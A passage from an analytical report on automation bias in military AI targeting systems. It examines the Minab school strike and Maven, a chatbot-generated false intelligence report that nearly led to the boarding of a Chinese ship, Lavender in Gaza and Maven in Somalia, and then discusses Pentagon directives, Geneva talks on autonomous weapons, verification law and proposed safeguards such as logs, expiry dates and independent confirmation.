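| CNN | July 2026 | Nearly 200 children and adults |
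| Press TV | July 2026 | 168 |
| O'Connor | November 2026 | 156, including 120 children |

Lawfare's figure, at least 175, falls within the same range.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, nearly nine months after the strike. By comparison, it published its report on the Vincennes the same year the ship shot down the airliner. In July, three sources told CNN that the Minab investigation had been with a military command for months, and that leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that is standard in such cases (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). The same week, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

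Officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible for the strike, so the main open question is how it happened. The Straits Times reports that a UN mission has found grounds to believe that American forces committed war crimes in Iran, but such a finding alone would not show what Maven recommended.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces almost boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false American intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident in September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), citing four anonymous sources.

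Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

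Commanders began preparing an interception. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

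Many outlets have carried the story, but they all repeat CNN's account and add no independent confirmation. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. One of the four sources said the report had "almost started a war", but that is a judgment about what China would have done, which nobody can check. A boarding would have started a serious dispute with China, but a search would also have shown that the nuclear parts did not exist, and both governments would have had reasons to stop there.

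Even with that caution, this is the closest that a modern AI system's advice is publicly known to have come to causing inadvertent escalation between major powers. An analyst asked a chatbot a question, got a wrong answer and passed it on in a report whose familiar layout apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence, which its readers were used to believing. They could not easily tell which statements came from an intercept and which the chatbot had inferred. The case lacked two features of the chain of events that most pessimists describe, machine speed and a second system reacting to the first.

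A report like this also puts pressure on commanders to act on thin evidence, because few things seem worse to miss than a shipment of nuclear components. But such shipments are so rare that even a fairly accurate chatbot could easily raise more false alarms than real ones. The analyst presumably had some reason to ask about this ship, which would make the alarm more likely to be real, but the report still needed an independent check before anyone launched an aircraft.

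Someone did make that check, so the incident is also evidence that human review can work. The strength of that evidence depends on why the officials looked again. A rule requiring them to trace the report to its sources before any boarding would probably catch the next error, but one official's curiosity might not. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching them. The sources did not say how many of those errors officials found in time.

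### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israeli forces have reportedly used several AI systems to choose targets in Gaza since October 2023. The two best known are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Most public claims about Lavender come from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that interviewed Israeli intelligence officers. RUSI, a British defence institute, considers the magazine's facts contentious and points out that nobody can fully check them unless Israel opens its systems to outsiders.

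The main dispute is over how carefully people checked Lavender's output. According to the reports, the human check was cursory and took less than a minute. Israel's military says it uses such systems only to manage intelligence, and that they show correlations in the data and do not create targets. RUSI argues that such a tool would still be a decision-support system, and that analysts would still need to know how it links a person to a militant group and how reliable that link is. It also argues that the number of strikes makes it hard to believe that people thoroughly analyzed every target.

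The length of a review is only indirect evidence of its quality. An analyst who had already studied a person for a week could confirm the target in 20 seconds, and another could spend ten minutes on an unfamiliar file and learn nothing. The share of Lavender's suggestions that reviewers rejected would be more informative, particularly the share of its wrong suggestions that they rejected.

The magazine also reports that Israel's military considered a misidentification rate of about 10% tolerable. This could mean that one in ten of the people marked is not a militant, or that the software marks one in ten of the people who are not militants. In a hypothetical population of a million adults, 30,000 of them militants, software that misclassified 10% of each group would mark 27,000 militants and 97,000 other people. The first meaning is much more likely, since an army would have little use for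 a list on which nearly four in five names were wrong.

On that reading, the formula for the engagement threshold implies that an army that attacks people with a 90% chance of being militants acts as if killing the wrong person were at most nine times as bad as letting a militant go. The 10% is an average, and some people on the list would have had a far lower chance of being militants. An army that attacked them too would be placing an even lower value on avoiding a mistake.

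Strikes on correctly identified militants may have killed more civilians than strikes on people wrongly marked as militants. According to the same reporting, commanders worked with fixed limits on how many civilians a strike could kill, allegedly 15 to 20 for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. If an army attacked 1,000 marked people, 100 of whom were not militants, and each strike killed one bystander on average, far below the reported limits, 1,100 civilians would die. Avoiding every misidentification would save 200 of them, the 100 people wrongly marked and the 100 bystanders near them. A better classifier could not prevent the other 900 deaths, because they would occur in strikes on real militants, within the limits that commanders chose.

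RUSI suggests that planning software could also help protect civilians by showing how many of them each choice of weapon and time would endanger, faster than a person could work it out. This could lead a commander to pick a smaller bomb or cancel the strike. Israel says that its models do estimate civilian harm, and RUSI sees no reason to doubt their accuracy. RUSI concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting when it could have used AI to refine that targeting.

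As in Iran, the list of prepared targets eventually ran down. RUSI reports that Israeli forces apparently moved towards striking newly found targets, which leaves less time to estimate civilian harm. If this happens in other wars, a system's record in the first week will be a poor guide to its record in the third month, when staff have used up the targets they had time to study.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

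Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, has tried to measure a targeting system's effect from outside the military. In Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), it compared American strikes in Somalia before and after the first version of Maven arrived there in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

Somalia is a useful place to study Project Maven's performance. Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book covers the project's history, reported fairly precisely when the software arrived there. American forces had already been carrying out strikes and raids in the country for more than a decade, which allows a comparison of operations before and after Maven. Maven's developers also first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the software should have been better suited to that country than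 to most.

A before-and-after comparison is weak because other things changed too. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian deaths even without new software. The number of strikes that Maven supported is still classified, so the "after" group may include many in which it played no part. Researchers often address such problems by comparing the trend with that in a similar place that didn't get the new system. Iraq and Syria are unsuitable for this comparison because Maven reached them in the same month as Somalia.

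A further difficulty is that software can change which targets a force attacks. The following invented figures show how strikes could become more precise and more harmful at the same time:

| | Strikes | Strikes that harm civilians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software: remote camps | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Without software: towns | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| **Without software: total** | **100** | **10** | **10%** |
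| With software: remote camps | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| With software: towns | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| **With software: total** | **300** | **54** | **18%** |

In this example, the software makes each strike less likely to harm civilians in both kinds of place. But it also finds many more targets in towns, so the overall share of harmful strikes nearly doubles and their number rises more than fivefold. A general who claimed greater precision and a researcher who reported greater harm would both be right, but the number of harmful strikes matters most to people living in the towns.

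The headline of the version in The Intercept, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is therefore accurate about the order of events but could mislead readers about the cause. The analysis is a good answer to the claim that Maven obviously protected civilians in Somalia, because a large benefit should have been visible, but it is weak evidence that Maven made things worse. Claims of greater precision are hard to prove for the same reasons, but the armed forces that make them have the strike records and could publish a better comparison.

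Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's contribution is known. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the results of a second review have never been published.

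If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the attack was still a mistake. A person had to decide whose vehicle it was and what its occupants intended, because a detector does not do that. This case would have counted as a success in a test of the software. The detection also drew the Americans' attention to a vehicle they would otherwise have missed, which put its occupants at risk of being killed if the Americans misjudged them.

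### What strike-level records would add

There is no count of errors for the Iran campaign's 13,000 strikes. One wrong target is known, a school full of children, but reporters looked much harder at it than at thousands of other sites, so the error rate could be higher than one in 13,000. Estimating the rate would require inspecting a random sample. If inspectors visited 300 sites at random and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%, which could still mean as many as 130 wrong strikes.

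Even with an error rate, a researcher could not tell what the software contributed without a record of each decision. The record would need to show what the system recommended, the confidence score it gave, how old its data were, what the reviewer changed and what investigators later found at the site. It would also have to include the targets that people rejected. Without those, a researcher could not tell whether errors came from the list or the review, since a careful reviewer with a bad list might approve as many wrong targets as a careless one with a good list.

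A comparison group is harder to get during a war, because commanders give the software to the units that need it most, which also have the most difficult targets. Armed forces could make a fair comparison afterwards by taking several hundred old target files for which the truth is now known, planting some out-of-date records among them, and having trained teams review the same files with and without the software. The teams would not face the time pressure of war, but the armed forces could at least learn whether the software helps people notice when the records list a school as a base.

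Militaries may not be collecting the information they would need to judge how well these systems perform. +972 reported that Israel's military stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, and RUSI saw no sign that it was trying to learn from its errors. Maven can process damage reports, but these mainly record whether a weapon hit and destroyed its target, so the strike on the school in Minab might have counted as a success. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm specialist who recommends tactical patience, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. In his view, checking afterwards whether a decision was right matters more than whether a person or a machine made it.

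## Training, procedures and rules

American forces changed their targeting software after the strike on the school in Minab, and the White House has ordered a new version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. But most rules that governments have written or debated concern weapons that choose their own targets, whereas people approved the Minab strike.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

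The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve some new autonomous weapons. The directive covers fully autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover separate software that recommends targets.

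Under this boundary, the directive covers a ranking program built into a missile launcher, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as alerting an operator to possible targets and ranking the selected ones. Oddly, it does not cover a similar program at a headquarters that directs a hundred launchers.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year. Tan (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua summary of a Washington Post article, that the government had published no new version by late September. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders may never see some of the new rules. It does not mention automation bias or specify whether the directive should cover decision support.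 It does separately order a policy on AI in national security systems, standard testing methods and a training curriculum, all of which could apply to decision support.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support explicitly. Under their proposal, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The Pentagon would keep logs and readable records of the system's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right.

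The best argument against extending the directive is that decision support has no clear boundary. A rule for everything that influences a strike could cover maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets. Approval by senior officials may suit a missile whose design changes every few years, but it would suit software that changes every week poorly, and staff would have to keep using older tools while they waited. Reviewing every target at every stage would also be slow. With five stages at two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work.

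These are good reasons not to copy the weapons procedure unchanged, but they do not justify leaving out targeting software altogether. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes targets, ranks them or recommends force, and could require tests and logs instead of senior approval for every update.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson reports that a House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations. "Operational planning" is vague enough to make the policy's scope unclear again. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the annual defence bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law, but it does not detail what human judgment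 would involve.

### Automation bias in international texts

The United States initiated the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and includes no test of whether the training works.

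The Geneva talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a single line on automation bias, calling on states to take measures to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible". The draft also called for understandable displays, operator training and limits on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out on its own.

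The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The clause on automation bias could therefore help someone who launches or monitors such a weapon. It would not apply to an officer who approves a list of recommended targets, even though that officer has many more chances to follow wrong advice.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats pushed for late deletions. One deleted provision would have required people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays reporting from The Washington Post. Tan adds that the deletions included requirements for systems to operate predictably and reliably. Neither account lists the clause on automation bias among the deletions,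 but both accounts may be incomplete.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Some governments read it more narrowly. In a machine-generated transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye's delegate says that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate wants each state to choose its own methods of human control.

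The review conference in November 2026 did not authorise treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. By one campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but decisions under the convention require consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Even a binding instrument would leave most decision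 support to national rules unless states also widened the definition.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The Pentagon has not published how many wrong records the changes have caught.

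The independence of such a second check depends more on the data it uses than on which program runs it. At Minab, the wrong label came from a record that people had compiled. If Maven compares that record with recent images and the school's public website, its errors should be largely unrelated to the record's. If it only rereads the target database, it will repeat the mistake. Where Maven produced the original label from an image, the same model may confuse the same kinds of building again, even with a newer image.

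Suppose a list has 1,000 buildings, 20 of which are no longer military. A software check against new images catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or 49. Examining the 65 flagged buildings at 15 minutes each would take analysts about 16 hours, compared with 250 hours for the whole list. This would be a good use of the software, but four buildings that are no longer military would remain on the list without a flag. Treating the absence of a flag as clearance is also automation bias, and it would make analysts less likely to find those four than they were before the check.

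Maven also cannot correct the military's master databases, so a warning could prevent one strike but leave the wrong record in place for the next planner. Somebody still has to correct it, and one useful measure of the reforms would be how long flagged records stay uncorrected.

### The duty to verify the system as well as the target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes the rule as likely to be customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

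Most legal writing about this duty focuses on the operator's time, knowledge and biases, but Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage in the use of a decision-support system. First, somebody decides which groups of people or objects are lawful targets. Somebody then chooses a method for sorting individuals into targets and non-targets, and the features it will use. After the classification, the force has to identify and locate the target. An error at any stage can put a civilian on the target list.

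Wolf illustrates the point with press reports about Israel's Lavender system, without assuming they are accurate. Lavender reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold as a target. The operator reportedly checked only whether the person was male. Suppose the system marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 100 were women. The check would remove the 30 women and leave 70 wrong names out of 970. The people who chose the threshold and the features could have prevented far more errors than the operator.

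Israel's military and some lawyers reply that a fair assessment must include the whole targeting process, in which people verify each target as they would without AI. That is reasonable if the later checks are as thorough as before, but the same checks let through more errors when the list of targets is longer.

The duty requires only the verification that is "feasible". A crew with a missile a minute away can verify very little, but a command that spends months installing a targeting system has time to test it on local data. Who owes the duty at the earlier stages is less clear. An engineer who selected a feature three years before the war hardly "decides upon" an attack, so in practice the duty probably falls on the commander who adopts the system and sets its threshold.

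### What training can be expected to do

Training is the most common remedy for automation bias, but there is little evidence that it works. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, although their knowledge of AI had no detectable effect. The comparison of Patriot with Aegis suggests that training can also teach crews to trust a machine too much. In the experiment on finding mines in sonar images, practice helped people far more than a briefing on the software's false-alarm rate.

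This favours practising the task, with known answers and planted errors, over lectures about AI. Operators also need to learn how their own system fails, something Patriot's trainers did not teach its crews. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend training commanders and technical staff as well, and they warn that people who repeatedly defer to a machine may lose the ability to make the assessment themselves. Regular exercises with the software switched off could slow that loss. These exercises take staff time but do not delay decisions in battle.

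### Procedures matched to failures

Armed forces could adopt several more specific measures without waiting for a treaty. No published trial appears to have tested any of them in a working headquarters or on a ship, so the evidence is indirect.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on target data | Old records | Low if staff renew records before a war | One simulation, indirectly |
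| Independent confirmation | Several reports from one source | Seconds to hours | Strong in theory |
| Limit on approvals per hour | Approval as a formality | High | None direct |
| Logs of overrides | No record of who corrects whom | Very low | None direct |
| Incident reports and suspension | Repeated errors | Low for reports, high for suspension | One inconclusive precedent |
| Responsible-AI officer | Known faults that nobody passes on | Low unless the officer approves each strike | None direct |
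| Notification between rivals | An accident that looks deliberate | None before firing | Experts' opinion; one discouraging experiment |

If records had expiry dates, an expired record would be kept off strike lists until somebody rechecked it. Suppose 1% of buildings in a database change their use each year. After ten years without checks, nearly 10% of the records will be wrong. If analysts check every record once a year, about 0.5% will be wrong at any time. Checking 20,000 buildings at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. The record of a mobile missile launcher would need to expire within hours, and some records of real threats would expire while no sensor was free to find the threats again.

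The system has to block the use of expired records, because commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data before the Minab strike. In the COBALT simulations, operators also relied on old data even when they were shown its age. A block can still fail if hurried analysts renew records without looking at them, so someone should recheck a sample of the renewals.

A rule of independent confirmation would require a second source that does not share a sensor or record with the first. The mathematics of correlated errors strongly supports this rule. Staff could apply it only if displays listed the origin of each report. Someone traced the false report about the Chinese ship to a chatbot in time, and the rule would make that kind of check compulsory. Checking would not always help, as when the frigate Hessen called its allies without success. A crew under missile attack would need an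 exemption.

A limit on how many targets each officer can approve per hour openly trades speed for proper checks. If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can approve 12 targets an hour, and a thousand decisions an hour would require 84 officers. None of the experiments on reliance varied review time enough to show where the limit should be. The right limit surely differs between a familiar airfield and a person in a crowded town. Staff might evade the limit by putting 50 buildings into one approval. Still, it would force commanders who want more strikes to find more reviewers, whereas now they can give each reviewer less time.

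Logs could supply the evidence missing from almost every dispute about these systems, although they don't stop the first mistake. The software can record most of this evidence automatically. But officers may accept more bad advice if they believe that superiors will count overrides against them, so the people who study the logs should not also write the officers' evaluations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the system's written reasoning. They would require suppliers to make it faithful, because it is useful only if it reflects how the system reached its answer.

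Incident reporting works best when it includes near misses. Under the December 2025 Geneva draft, states would investigate incidents with autonomous weapons that may have broken the law of war. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship would not qualify, because it involved no autonomous weapon. People in civil aviation learn a great deal from reports of errors that hurt nobody, and armed forces could do the same with some extra paperwork after each incident.

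Hudson would add a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The rule would put pressure on a military that has still not released its findings on Minab. It could also do harm if the software had little to do with the error or if staff made more mistakes without the software, and an enemy could try to trigger a suspension with false reports. The closest precedent is the Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot units, which was not tested because no more missiles came. A sensible version of the rule would suspend only the suspected function, such as recommending buildings from old records, and leave missile defence running.

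A responsible-AI officer would know the system's limits and current faults and make sure others knew them too. Someone in this job might have told the new shift on the Gettysburg that the ship's IFF was failing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a different role, an accountable person who would answer for a particular engagement. Combining the two roles would be a mistake, because an officer who had to approve every strike would have little time to look for faults, and colleagues might feel less need to check for themselves.

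Rivals could agree to notify each other quickly when an uncrewed system makes a mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to do this for accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion. Giving notice does not delay firing, but it reveals a weakness and requires the sender to discover the error quickly.

The rival also has to believe the notice. Suppose it thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If the sender would give notice after 90% of accidents but claim an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks, the notice should raise the rival's estimate of the probability of an accident to 75%. If the sender would claim an accident after 90% of deliberate attacks too, the notice should not change that estimate. A government can make its notices more believable by sharing sensor data and withdrawing the system that failed. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's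 experiment on retaliation suggests that blaming the software may not be enough.
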